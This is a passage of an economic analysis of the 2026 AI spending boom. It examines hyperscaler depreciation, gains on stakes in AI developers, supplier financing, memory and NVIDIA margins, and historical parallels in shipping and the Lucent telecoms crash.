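Suppose buyers spend $100 billion every year on equipment that lasts five years, and the sellers keep $60 billion of it as profit. The sellers book that profit in the year of the sale. The buyers deduct only a fifth of the cost, $20 billion, in the first year. In the second year they deduct $20 billion for each of two batches of equipment, and the charge keeps growing until they have five batches in use. Before any AI revenue, the results are:

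| Year | Sellers' profit | Buyers' depreciation | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 billion | $20 billion | +$40 billion |
| 2 | $60 billion | $40 billion | +$20 billion |
| 3 | $60 billion | $60 billion | 0 |
| 4 | $60 billion | $80 billion | −$20 billion |
| 5 | $60 billion | $100 billion | −$40 billion |

After that, the combined result stays at minus $40 billion a year, which is what the equipment costs to make. In cash, the two groups lose $40 billion every year from the start, because the buyers pay out $100 billion and the sellers keep only $60 billion. After five years they are $200 billion poorer, but their reported profits add up to zero because the buyers haven't yet deducted $200 billion of their spending.

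Steady spending therefore lowers total profit unless the equipment earns money. By year five, the equipment has to earn $40 billion a year, after running costs, for the two groups together to break even. The buyers need it to earn $100 billion a year to cover their depreciation.

Fast growth in spending hides the problem. If spending grew by 50% a year, the sellers' profit would rise just fast enough to offset the extra depreciation, and combined profit would stay at $40 billion through year five. If spending grew by 80% in the second year and 20% in the third, combined profit would rise from $40 billion to $52 billion, then drop to $30 billion. Those growth rates are close to what analysts expected in May for 2026 and 2027. So combined profit can fall while spending is still rising and sellers are earning record profits.

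The example exaggerates in one respect, because sellers keep much less than 60% of what buyers spend on buildings and power equipment. But buyers record the cost even later, because buildings last far longer than chips and depreciation starts only when a data centre goes into service.

### Depreciation at Alphabet

Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the third quarter, 49% more than a year earlier. Rijo reports that the company's capex on equipment and buildings grew by 114% to $51.4 billion, about six times the depreciation it deducted from profit. Depreciation is growing faster than in the first half of the year, when it rose 43%, based on figures in Alphabet's second-quarter filing (Alphabet, 2026).

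So far Alphabet has absorbed the extra depreciation easily. Without it, third-quarter operating income would have grown by about 39% instead of 30%. But if Alphabet kept its capex at $51.4 billion a quarter, its depreciation would eventually reach the same amount. That is slightly more than its current operating income before depreciation, about $49 billion, so Alphabet would have to grow a lot to keep its profits up. Depreciation would take around six years to catch up with spending on servers and decades for buildings, and the new equipment should bring in revenue in the meantime. Google Cloud's operating income tripled in a year to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

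Depreciation explains only part of the gap between Alphabet's profit and its cash. Operating cash flow fell 13%, which Rijo attributes mostly to working capital, such as unpaid customer bills and inventory. Inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September. Much of that may be Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips, which it now sells to other companies as complete systems.

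Selling TPU systems puts Alphabet on both sides of the timing gap, because it generally books the hardware revenue as soon as the customer takes control. These sales contributed meaningfully to third-quarter revenue growth, so part of Alphabet's growth now depends on other companies' capex.

### The dispute over useful lives

A company spreads the cost of equipment over the years it estimates the equipment will last, so a longer estimate means a smaller yearly charge against profit. Servers that cost $60 billion reduce profit by $10 billion a year if the estimate is six years, or by $20 billion a year if it is three.

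In a post on X on 10 November 2025, Michael Burry accused the hyperscalers of inflating their profits by depreciating their chips over longer periods. He argued that they should not be extending these periods, because NVIDIA releases new chips every two or three years. He estimated that the hyperscalers would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that in 2028 Oracle's profit would be overstated by 26.9% and Meta's by 20.8%.

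He was right that the companies had lengthened their assumptions. By late 2025 their filings gave these lives for servers:

| Company | Assumed life | Recent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 6 years | Raised from 4 in 2023 |
| Microsoft | 6 years | Raised from 4 in mid-2022 |
| Oracle | 6 years | Raised from 5 in mid-2024 |
| Meta | 5.5 years | Raised from 5 in January 2025 |
| Amazon | 5 or 6 years | Raised to 6 in 2024; cut to 5 for some servers in January 2025 |

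Most of these changes came before the largest purchases of AI chips, when the companies were mainly running ordinary servers that did last longer than expected. Meta lengthened the useful lives it assumes, which it expected to lower its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. In the same month, Amazon shortened its own for some equipment because it said technology was developing faster, particularly in AI. Two companies with similar equipment and good engineers reached opposite conclusions, so these estimates evidently leave a lot of room for judgment. Companies can also revise them later, and Alphabet lists useful lives among the estimates it reviews on an ongoing basis.

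NVIDIA replied to Burry in a memo to analysts, saying that customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because they use them for that long. Colette Kress, its finance chief at the time, said that A100 chips shipped about six years earlier were still running at full capacity. Michael Intrator, who runs the cloud company CoreWeave, said its A100s were fully booked. He added that when a contract for some of its newer H100 chips expired, CoreWeave quickly rented them again at 95% of the original price.

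Burry answered that a chip can be busy without being very profitable, much as an airline keeps old planes for the holiday rush. He has a point, especially during a shortage, when customers who can't get enough new chips will pay for old ones, as they did for DDR3 memory. Full use of six-year-old chips in 2025 is good evidence that they don't wear out after three years, but weak evidence of what they would earn if new chips were plentiful. Hourly rents for H100s on the open market also fell by well over half between 2023 and late 2025, although CoreWeave did well on one contract.

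Spreading a chip's cost evenly over its life can overstate early profit even if the owner correctly estimates how long the chip will last. Suppose a chip works for six years but its rental income falls by 30% a year as better chips arrive. The owner earns about 74% of the chip's lifetime income in the first three years but deducts only half of its cost. Reported profit is therefore too high in those years and too low later.

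Alphabet's accounts give a rough upper limit on the distortion. If Alphabet depreciated all its equipment over six years but the equipment lasted only three, correcting the difference would at most double its depreciation. Third-quarter operating income would then have been up to $8.4 billion, or 21%, lower. If the equipment lasted four years, the reduction would be at most about 10%. The true figures must be lower, because some of the depreciation is on buildings.

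The assumed life of the equipment also matters less in the long run than the argument implies. In the $100 billion example, combined profit reaches its low of minus $40 billion in year three if buyers write off equipment over three years, and in year six if they write it off over six. Once spending stops growing, depreciation rises to match it, whatever life the company assumes. Companies that have assumed too long a life will also have to write off equipment that they retire early, so they report the remaining cost then.

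### When a rising stake counts as profit

Gains on stakes in other companies raised reported profits in 2026 far more than depreciation assumptions did. For example, a hyperscaler might own 10% of a private AI developer and value the stake at $10 billion. If new investors then buy shares at a price that values the whole developer at $300 billion, the hyperscaler's stake is worth $30 billion. The hyperscaler adds the $20 billion increase to its profit before tax, although it has sold nothing.

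Alphabet reported $99.0 billion of gains on shares in the second quarter. Of this, $77.4 billion came from marking up stakes in private companies, and most of the rest came from publicly traded shares. Only $0.3 billion came from shares it had sold. Fortune (2026) attributes most of the gains to Anthropic and to SpaceX, which makes rockets and the Grok AI models. The gains added $77.1 billion to profit after tax, or $6.26 of the $9.11 Alphabet earned per share.

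Amazon's gains were smaller but still large. Amazon (2026) booked a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic investments in the first quarter. In the second quarter, it recorded $53.4 billion of other income, primarily from Anthropic (Amazon, *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year*, 2026). That income helped lift net income to $62.6 billion from $18.2 billion a year earlier, while operating income rose only to $27.5 billion from $19.2 billion.

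These gains are real, since Alphabet's shareholders own a stake that other investors think is worth far more than before. But the profit recurs only if the stake rises by as much again every year. A one-off gain of a dollar is worth a dollar to shareholders (less after tax), but applying a P/E of 20 values it at $20. Anyone who valued Alphabet at 20 times its second-quarter profit, multiplied by four for a full year, would have been paying for a gain that large every three months forever.

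This can reverse quickly, as it did in the next quarter. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings, compared with a gain of $10.7 billion a year earlier. Its net income fell by 24% although its operating income rose by 30%, Xinhua reports. The loss on shareholdings reduced net income by $6.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026). Amazon's net income also fell, from $21.2 billion to $20.7 billion, mainly because it had booked $9.5 billion of Anthropic gains in the same quarter of 2025, according to Amazon (2026). Its operating income rose by more than 60%.

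Stakes in listed companies are especially volatile because Alphabet has to value them at the market price every quarter. At the end of June it held $94 billion of SpaceX shares, all under restrictions on selling. A 10% fall in SpaceX's price would therefore reduce Alphabet's pre-tax profit by about $9.4 billion, and it could do little to avoid the loss. The same will apply to stakes in Anthropic once its shares are listed.

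### Why growth rates for 2026 differ

Analysts put second-quarter profit growth at either 51% or about 30%, depending on whether they count gains from marking up the value of stakes in other companies. *Blowout Earnings Raise the Floor; Technical Breakout Raises the Ceiling* (Buchbinder and Turnquist, 2026) gets the lower figure by excluding these gains at Alphabet and Amazon.

By the companies' own figures, Amazon and Alphabet gained about $119 billion after tax, assuming Amazon paid tax on its gains at the same rate as Alphabet. S&P 500 companies earned roughly $600 billion in the same quarter of 2025, so a gain of that size adds about 20 percentage points to earnings growth. Gains on the two companies' stakes in a handful of businesses therefore supplied about two-fifths of the index's headline growth.

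The gains also exaggerate how far the quarter exceeded expectations. Before companies started reporting, analysts expected growth of 23.6%, and *Stay the Course* (Stoltzfus, 2026) noted that the result was more than twice as high. (John Stoltzfus works for Oppenheimer Asset Management, which is unrelated to Goldman's Peter Oppenheimer.) Without the gains, companies still beat the forecast by an impressive 7 or 8 points. Stoltzfus also counted three sectors whose profits had more than doubled, including communication services, which contains Alphabet, and consumer discretionary, which contains Amazon.

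One-off items can also make profits look worse than they are. Health care was the only sector whose profits fell. The drop was 7.5%, but Buchbinder and Turnquist report an 18% rise excluding special charges at companies such as Merck and Gilead.

Their estimate of AI's contribution differs from Goldman's for the same reason. They attribute about three-quarters of headline growth to AI, or some 37 of 50 points, but this includes 20 points of mark-ups. Without the mark-ups, AI contributes about 17 of 30 points, a little over half, which is close to Goldman's "about half".

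The same arithmetic explains nearly all of the difference between two Goldman forecasts of S&P 500 earnings growth for the whole of 2026. EconoTimes' *Goldman Sachs Sets 8,700 S&P 500 Target as 2027 Earnings Growth Slows* (2026) reports a forecast of 36%, while Ben Snider's team at Goldman forecast about 30%, leaving out stake gains. From January to September, Alphabet and Amazon reported net gains of roughly $197 billion before tax, or about $154 billion after tax. S&P 500 companies earned around $2.4 trillion in 2025, including perhaps $24 billion of similar gains. Adding the gains back raises the 30% growth to about 35%.

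In the third quarter, stakes in other companies lowered the index's growth by nearly 4 points, because Alphabet had a loss on its stakes and Amazon did not have another large gain from Anthropic. *Why strong headline earnings growth needs a closer look* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a mid-October estimate of 29% growth from the data company FactSet, made before either company reported. Growth including stake gains will probably look poor again in the second quarter of 2027, when profits will be compared with the windfall of 2026.

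### When a seller invests in its customer

Supplier financing is the circular financing that Kevin Webb and other sceptics object to. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer and the developer spends it on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker books $10 billion of revenue. It doesn't deduct the investment as a cost, because it owns shares in the developer. If those products cost $4 billion to make, its profit rises by $6 billion even though its cash falls by $4 billion.

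On 18 November 2025, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic announced a deal of this kind. NVIDIA would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, which would run on NVIDIA's systems. The two suppliers' investments could therefore fund at most half of Anthropic's purchases.

Whether such a deal inflates profit depends on the customer. If Anthropic's own customers pay it enough to cover its bills, the sale is as real as any other, and the investment only made it happen sooner. If they don't, the supplier has in effect given its products away, and it reports the loss later, when it writes down its stake in Anthropic. Telecoms equipment makers took similar losses on loans to their customers in 2000 and 2001. So far Anthropic looks like a good customer. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly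 twice its computing and infrastructure expenses, though it has other costs and has promised to buy far more in future.

Suppliers can also help their customers without giving them money. Alphabet guarantees some payments that other companies owe on data centres. The most it could have to pay rose from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025 to $43.8 billion in June 2026, but it recorded a liability of only $0.8 billion because it thinks large defaults are unlikely. It has also agreed to provide up to $20 billion to one strategic investment in stages through 2030, if that business meets operational and financial targets. This would also be supplier financing if the business buys Alphabet's chips or computing.

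Supplier financing is hard to measure for the whole market, but Alphabet's accounts suggest a limit. In the first half of 2026, the company invested $22.1 billion in private companies, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier. Even if every dollar came back as cloud revenue, which is implausible, it would make up about half of Google Cloud's revenue for the period but less than a tenth of Alphabet's. At the cloud business's third-quarter profit margin, that revenue would yield about $8 billion of operating income in six months, a fifth of what Alphabet earned in the third quarter alone.

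Anthropic's growth raises Alphabet's and Amazon's profits in two ways. Anthropic rents computing from both companies, and both report gains on their stakes in it when its valuation rises. If Anthropic's growth disappointed, they could lose cloud revenue and report losses on their stakes in the same quarter.

### The size of each effect

On Snider's forecast, S&P 500 companies will earn about $3.1 trillion in 2026 without stake gains. Against that total, the accounting effects are:

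| Item | What it does to profit | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Stake gains | Inflate 2026 profit with income that may not recur | $154 billion after tax by September, at Alphabet and Amazon |
| Supplier financing | Inflates profit only if the customer can't pay in the end | Uncertain; at Alphabet, at most about $8 billion before tax in six months |
| Useful lives that are too long | Shift cost to later years | Up to about $90 billion a year before tax if Burry is right, and nothing if the companies are |
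| Gap between capex and depreciation | Shifts cost to later years | About $710 billion of the hyperscalers' 2026 spending, before tax |

Burry's original figure works out to about $59 billion a year. The table uses a figure 50% higher because forecasts of 2026 capex have risen by about half since late 2025. After tax, the higher figure is only a little over 2% of the index's profit, although it would matter much more to Oracle or Meta.

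The last row assumes that hyperscalers spend $777 billion evenly through 2026, all on equipment that lasts six years, and start depreciating it at once. They would then deduct only about $65 billion of it from that year's profit. Some of the money will go into buildings, which last longer, so the actual amount left for later years is probably larger.

Accounting therefore explains only a small part of the profit boom. If we exclude stake gains and accept Burry's estimate in full, S&P 500 profits would still rise about 27% in 2026. But the hyperscalers will have to deduct the $710 billion from their profits over the following years, whether or not the equipment earns enough to cover it.

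## Whether chipmakers can keep their profit margins

Chipmakers could meet analysts' sales forecasts and still earn much less than analysts expect if their operating margins fell. A company's operating margin is the percentage of revenue it keeps after paying its operating costs, but before interest and tax.

Suppose a chipmaker sells $100 billion of chips a year at a 60% margin, earning $60 billion. If competition leads it to cut prices by a third and customers respond by buying 50% more chips, revenue stays at $100 billion. But 50% more chips cost 50% more to make, so costs rise from $40 billion to $60 billion. The margin drops to 40% and profit falls by a third, to $40 billion, even though customers spend as much as before. To earn $60 billion again at the lower margin, the company would need $150 billion of revenue.

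### Margins in late 2026

| Company | Latest quarter ended | Operating margin | Ten-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | October 2026 | 67% | about 26% (fiscal 2014–2023) |
| Micron | September 2026 | 81% | about 22% (fiscal 2016–2025) |
| SK Hynix | September 2026 | 80% | about 24% (2015–2024) |
| Samsung's chip division | September 2026 | 72% | about 25% (2015–2024) |

The latest margins are based on results published by NVIDIA and SK hynix (2026), on Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026), and on the Micron figures in 박 (Park), *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (2026). Each average is a company's total operating profit over ten years divided by its total revenue over those years, using its annual accounts.

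NVIDIA's average is a poor guide to what it should earn now, because for most of those years it mainly sold graphics cards for video games. The memory makers' averages are more informative, because those companies still sell much the same kinds of product to many of the same customers. All three lost money on memory in 2023.

NVIDIA's margin has already started to fall. In August Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, lowered expectations for the next year's gross margin, which subtracts only the cost of making the products, to 72–73%. Moriarty (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'*, reports that NVIDIA was absorbing higher costs. In November the company forecast a gross margin of 71–72% for the current quarter, down from 74.8%. The revenue and cost forecasts listed by secwatch.observer imply that operating profit will grow 6% from the previous quarter, to about $82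 billion, while revenue grows 12%. At the old gross margin, NVIDIA would earn about $4 billion more.

Memory is a large part of the cost of NVIDIA's systems, so some of that $4 billion is probably going to memory makers. The S&P 500 is partly hedged against memory becoming cheap again. Samsung and SK Hynix aren't in the index, so its main loser would be Micron, while NVIDIA and the hyperscalers would save money.

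Fast revenue growth can also outweigh a falling margin for a while. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026), NVIDIA expects revenue to grow by about 75% in the fiscal year ending in January 2028. If it does, operating profit would rise by about 18% even if the operating margin fell from 67% to 45%. A fall in margins would hurt profit far more in 2028, when analysts expect hyperscalers' spending to grow by only about 9%.

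### How a shortage sets the price of memory

Most of the boom in memory profits comes from DRAM, the chips that hold the data a processor is working on. AI processors need a fast, stacked version called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Making HBM takes roughly three times the factory capacity of the same amount of ordinary DRAM, so when makers switch production to HBM, ordinary DRAM also becomes scarce.

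DRAM from different companies is nearly interchangeable, so the makers normally compete on price. But a new factory takes years to build, so if demand jumps, the price rises until enough buyers stop buying. Data-centre owners are slow to stop, because paying more for memory costs them less than leaving an expensive server unfinished. Phone and computer makers are under more pressure. Samsung's own phone, television and appliance business lost 0.8 trillion won (about $0.6 billion) in the third quarter, while its chip division earned 106.5 trillion. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* notes that Micron's consumer unit was the only one shipping less memory.

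Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together sold about $238 billion of chips, nearly all of them memory, in their latest quarters. At that pace, they would sell more in a year than the whole chip industry did in 2025, which was nearly $800 billion, according to SiliconANGLE.

Much of Micron's revenue growth appears to come from higher prices. Its revenue was 4.8 times that of a year earlier, but its operating costs were only 37% higher. If Micron sold its current output at last year's markup over cost, its quarterly revenue would be about $15.5 billion instead of $54.2 billion, and its operating profit would be $5 billion instead of $43.8 billion. Prices would have to fall by about 71% for that to happen. Standard DRAM contract prices fell by almost that much, roughly two-thirds, in 2018–19 and again in 2021–23.

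The high margins also extend beyond AI. 财联社 gives Micron's gross margins as 90% on memory for phones and PCs and 84% on memory for cars and industrial equipment, compared with 83% at the unit that serves the largest cloud companies. Car companies are paying high prices because they can't get enough memory, not for a breakthrough in AI, so the profit from the shortage should disappear when supply catches up.

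New factories can bring prices down very quickly because demand changes little with price. If a shortage had to double the price before a tenth of buyers gave up, a modest increase in supply could halve it again. At a margin of 80%, a chip that sells for $5 costs $1 to make. If the price halves to $2.50, the margin is still 60%, but profit per chip falls by 63%, from $4 to $1.50. If the price halves again to $1.25, the margin is 20%, close to the long-run average. A glut can last for years, because most of the cost is in equipment that makers have already bought, so they keep their factories running even when prices are low.

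### When new supply will arrive

Memory makers expect the shortage to last. Samsung predicts that it will get worse in 2027 (박 [Park], *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*, 2026), and SK Hynix expects it to persist through 2030 (Nam, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, 2026). On its October call, SK Hynix told analysts that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply. It also argued that building more factories no longer increases output proportionally, because advanced chips take more steps to make and each new generation adds less capacity.

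Taken at face value, these figures make an early glut unlikely. SK Hynix expects the DRAM market, measured by the amount of memory, to grow by about 25% in 2027. If supply kept growing at that rate and demand stayed at twice today's supply, closing the gap would take about three years.

Customers who fear a shortage often order more chips than they need, or place the same order with several suppliers, and cancel when chips become available, so some of the demand for chips may not be real. SK Hynix's finance chief also assumes that cloud companies' capital spending will grow by more than 60% in 2027, while the consensus forecast charted by Vanguard is about 42%.

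Meanwhile, chipmakers are adding capacity. SK Hynix expects its newest production site to reach full capacity by the end of 2026. Its capital spending will rise sharply in 2027, partly for the first factory at a new site in Yongin, according to 董 (Dong), *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that Micron spent $7.8 billion on new capacity in the quarter to May, and its cash-flow figures imply close to $11 billion in the next quarter.

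### What protects the margins

Long-term contracts are the memory makers' best new argument that they can keep their margins. SK Hynix has agreements with 14 large customers, usually for five years, that cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. The agreements set a price range and require deposits. Micron has signed similar agreements, which it called "transformational" (Micron, 2026). In the past, memory makers mostly renegotiated prices every few months.

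How much the long-term contracts protect chipmakers' margins depends on the lowest price they allow, which the companies haven't published. The deposits look small compared with revenue. Micron's long-term contract liabilities, which include customer prepayments, rose from $0.6 billion to $12.9 billion in one quarter, but that is only about three weeks of revenue. Solar-panel makers also signed long contracts for polysilicon, their main raw material, during a shortage in the 2000s, and many renegotiated or defaulted when the price collapsed. A customer the size of Microsoft is less likely to default, but it has more power to renegotiate.

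NVIDIA has other protections against competitors. Developers have written AI software for its CUDA programming platform since 2007, and much of it needs rewriting to run well on other chips. NVIDIA also releases a new generation of chips about once a year, so a rival that spends three years matching today's product will still be behind. NVIDIA has already shipped its latest system, Vera Rubin. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, including those of NVIDIA's rivals, and its capacity is limited. NVIDIA's $390 billion of supply commitments reserve scarce parts and production, leaving less for competitors.

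These advantages are considerable, and NVIDIA's margin has held up much longer than most people would have guessed in 2023. But a margin this high gives customers a strong reason to find alternatives. At a 75% gross margin, a chip that costs $10,000 to make sells for $40,000. A hyperscaler that spends $20 billion a year on such chips pays $15 billion more than they cost to make, enough to fund a very large chip-design team.

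Google and Amazon have both built such teams. Anthropic runs its Claude models on chips from Google, Amazon and NVIDIA, so software locks in the biggest buyers much less than it does a small company. Broadcom, which helps hyperscalers design their own chips, had $10.8 billion of AI chip revenue in a recent quarter, and NVIDIA's rival AMD had $5.8 billion of data-centre revenue. Both are far behind NVIDIA, which had $75.2 billion of data-centre revenue. But competition can lower NVIDIA's margin even if neither company overtakes it, because a hyperscaler with a good enough chip of its own can demand a discount on everything it still buys from NVIDIA.

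Chinese producers threaten a different part of the market. US export controls keep the most advanced chips and chip-making machines out of China, and NVIDIA's revenue forecast includes no data-centre processors sold there. Huawei therefore has a large home market in which to improve its AI chips. CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, can't yet match the Korean companies' best HBM, but it can make ordinary memory, which is earning some of the highest margins, according to Micron's figures.

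Memory margins therefore look more fragile than NVIDIA's, though they may take longer to fall than sceptics expect. NVIDIA's will probably fall gradually as large customers get alternatives. Snider's 2028 forecast for the S&P 500 allows for only a slight fall in chip margins, which seems reasonable for NVIDIA but optimistic for Micron if new capacity arrives on time.

### Ships that earned too much

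Dry bulk shipping, which carries coal, ore and grain, resembles the memory-chip business more closely than most industries do. Ships are largely interchangeable, new ones take about two years to build, and daily hire rates depend on how many are available. *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (Greenwood and Hanson, 2015) used data from 1976 to 2010 to study what happened to owners who bought ships when hire rates were high.

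They compared ships' current earnings, second-hand prices and orders for new ships with owners' later returns. These returns include income from hiring out the ship and any change in its resale value, minus what a safe investment would have paid. When earnings were high, ship prices were high and owners ordered many new ships, but later returns were low. High profits were therefore a reason to expect poor returns on new investment.

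The 2000s boom is the most dramatic case. In 2001 a five-year-old Panamax, a ship sized to fit the Panama Canal, cost $14 million and earned $5,325 a day. By December 2007 it cost $89 million and earned $61,000 a day. Buyers paid about seven times a year's hire income, before running costs, in 2001 but only four times at the peak. Relative to its earnings, the ship looked cheapest when it was most overpriced, the same pattern that the Molodovsky effect describes in shares.

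Shipowners responded by ordering more ships. *A Year of Decisions in Shipping* (Stopford, 2010) put orders over five years at more than $800 billion, half of it in 2007 and 2008, when new ships cost more than ever. In 2008, the main index of dry bulk rates fell by more than 90% in about seven months. The financial crisis caused much of that fall, but the new ships kept arriving for years afterwards.

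Greenwood and Hanson attribute the pattern to two mistakes. Owners expect a jump in demand to last longer than it does, and they underestimate how many ships their competitors will order. Suppose new trade requires 100 more ships, and 50 owners each order four. Each order looks modest, but together they add 200 ships. Greenwood and Hanson had to include both mistakes in their model to explain the data.

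Memory makers should be better than shipowners at avoiding gluts because they have far fewer competitors. Three companies make most of the world's DRAM. They watch each other closely, and a company with a third of the market loses a lot itself if it floods that market. But having few competitors evidently doesn't prevent gluts, since the same three companies dominated in 2023 and still built too much and lost money.

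The study applies less well to NVIDIA, which is more like a shipyard than a shipowner. The companies that buy chips and rent them out by the hour, such as CoreWeave and the hyperscalers' cloud businesses, are more like shipowners. They too have to guess how much capacity everyone else is adding. Chips become obsolete much sooner than ships, which can sail for 25 years, so an AI glut should clear faster, but the chips' owners would have less time to earn their money back.

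### When analysts expect the fastest growth

In *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (2019), the economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, Rafael La Porta and Andrei Shleifer tested whether investors do well by buying the companies that analysts are most optimistic about. For each December from 1981 to 2015, they sorted US shares into ten equal groups by analysts' forecasts of profit growth over roughly the next three to five years. Over the following year, the group with the lowest forecasts returned about 15% on average and the group with the highest about 3%.

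Companies in the top group had usually grown very fast before the forecast. Their growth then slowed, and analysts lowered their expectations over the next few years. The economists think the analysts' optimism has some basis. Fast growers include more future giants like Google than other companies do, but analysts overestimate how many.

*Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles* (2024), by the same economists, found a similar pattern for the whole market. When long-term forecasts for S&P 500 companies were unusually high, profits tended to disappoint and share returns over the next several years tended to be low. This is worrying for 2026, because the 20.2% that Owen Lamont cites is the same kind of forecast and exceeds its dot-com peak. But these forecasts go back only to the early 1980s, and much of the evidence comes from the dot-com boom. The comparison across companies is more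 reliable because it draws on thousands of shares.

Both results suggest that AI profits may grow more slowly than forecast, but neither shows that they will fall. The poor returns also came from shares whose prices reflected analysts' optimism. AI suppliers' valuations fell during 2026, so their share prices may already reflect some of the disappointment. Some companies also do far better than the average. NVIDIA's shareholders, for example, earned very high returns in years when high growth forecasts looked excessive.

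### Lucent and the telecoms crash

In 1999, the customers of telecoms equipment makers were spending heavily to build networks for the internet, much as NVIDIA's customers are now spending to build data centres. Lucent Technologies, which AT&T had spun off in 1996, was the largest of these equipment makers in the US. In March 2000 its return on equity was 36%, well above the 28% average for that era's technology leaders in the table by Oppenheimer and colleagues. Its shares were expensive at 38 times the profit analysts expected two years ahead, but far less so than Cisco's at 102 times or Nortel's at 86.

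Many of Lucent's customers were new phone and internet companies with little income, so Lucent lent them the money to buy its equipment. By 2000 it had committed about $8 billion to customer financing, more than a quarter of its annual revenue. Like today's suppliers that invest in AI developers, Lucent booked its profit on each sale immediately. It took a loss only when a customer failed to repay.

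One such customer was Winstar, which provided wireless internet connections to office buildings. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2 billion. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, and Lucent lost about $700 million.

The bad loans were only part of the damage. Once investors stopped funding the new phone companies, orders collapsed, including orders from customers that had never borrowed from Lucent. Lucent's annual reports show what happened to the businesses it still owned in 2002:

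| Fiscal year to September | Revenue | Net result for the company |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $28.9 billion | profit |
| 2001 | $21.3 billion | loss of $16.2 billion |
| 2002 | $12.3 billion | loss of $11.8 billion |

Lucent's revenue fell by 57% in two years. Its losses also included restructuring costs and write-downs. Lucent's customers were right about the technology, since people kept using the internet more every year, but they had built more network than they could pay for and stopped buying.

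NVIDIA is in a much stronger position than Lucent was in 2000. The hyperscalers, its biggest customers, can pay for most of their purchases from their own cash flow. Today's suppliers also tend to fund customers by buying shares in them, and the amounts are smaller relative to sales than Lucent's loans were. NVIDIA keeps 56% of its revenue as net profit, compared with 9% at Lucent in March 2000, so it has far more room to absorb a shock.

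If NVIDIA's sales halved with prices unchanged, its quarterly operating profit would fall 56%, from $77.5 billion to about $34 billion, which is the kind of fall Berezin has in mind. NVIDIA would still be one of the most profitable companies in the world, so its high margins would protect it from bankruptcy, but they would do much less to protect its shareholders.

NVIDIA's supply commitments are a closer parallel to the telecoms crash. Cisco ordered large quantities of parts while they were scarce, then in 2001 wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory it no longer expected to sell. NVIDIA's $390 billion of commitments equal about five quarters of its current operating profit. If a tenth of what it has agreed to buy proved useless, the write-off would be $39 billion, or half a quarter's operating profit, at a time when sales were already falling.

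## Whether AI can earn enough to justify the spending

Chipmakers' profits can last only if the data centres that use their chips eventually earn more than they cost. On 22 June 2026, Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang of Goldman Sachs compared the rise in AI companies' share prices with what AI might plausibly add to profits. According to Goldman Sachs' *Are US Stock Market Valuations Outpacing Fundamentals?* (2026), AI-related companies had gained about $27 trillion in market value since November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Wilson and Chang's baseline estimate put the extra income AI would bring US companies at only about $9 trillion in today's money.

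### How to value profits that don't exist yet

The $9 trillion is a present value. To calculate one, an economist estimates how much AI will add to the economy's output each year and how much of that will go to company owners instead of workers. The economist then discounts each year's amount, as the dividend discount model does with payouts, and adds up the results. The discount rate corresponds to the required return in that model.

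Press accounts of Goldman's earlier work give most of the inputs. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom*, reports that AI might add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for ten years, leaving output about 15% higher. In eWeek's *AI Boom Barely Begun, Goldman Sachs Says*, company owners get $8 trillion of a $20 trillion gain, or 40%. investingLive's *Goldman Sachs projects AI $8tn payoff* (2025) says the estimate covers the next 10 to 15 years. With a US economy of $30 trillion, a 15-year horizon and an assumed discount rate of 8%, a rough version looks like this:

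| Year | Extra output | Extra income to owners | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 trillion | $0.18 trillion | $0.17 trillion |
| 5 | $2.25 trillion | $0.90 trillion | $0.61 trillion |
| 10 | $4.50 trillion | $1.80 trillion | $0.83 trillion |
| 15 | $4.50 trillion | $1.80 trillion | $0.57 trillion |
| All 15 years | | $18.9 trillion | $9.2 trillion |

The total is close to Goldman's baseline partly by luck, since a different discount rate would have changed it by a trillion or two. More than 90% of the undiscounted income arrives after year four, so the estimate depends mostly on years that nobody can forecast well.

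### What would close the gap

The $27 trillion overstates what investors have paid for AI. Hyperscalers have large businesses that would have grown without AI, and November 2022 was close to the low point of a bear market. Wilson and Chang therefore calculated narrower totals, which 赵 reports. Companies whose business is more purely AI had gained about $14 trillion. Adding a quarter of the gains at the other AI-related companies brought the total to about $17 trillion, still nearly twice the baseline.

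More optimistic assumptions can justify these amounts. In the rough version above, each one changes the total as follows:

| Change to the assumptions | Present value |
|---|---|
| None | $9.2 trillion |
| Discount rate of 6% instead of 8% | $10.9 trillion |
| AI reaches its full effect in 5 years instead of 10 | $12.3 trillion |
| Owners get 60% of the gain instead of 40% | $13.8 trillion |
| US companies get half of the gain worldwide | $18.4 trillion |

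(The last row assumes that the US produces a quarter of the world's output and that AI raises output equally everywhere.)

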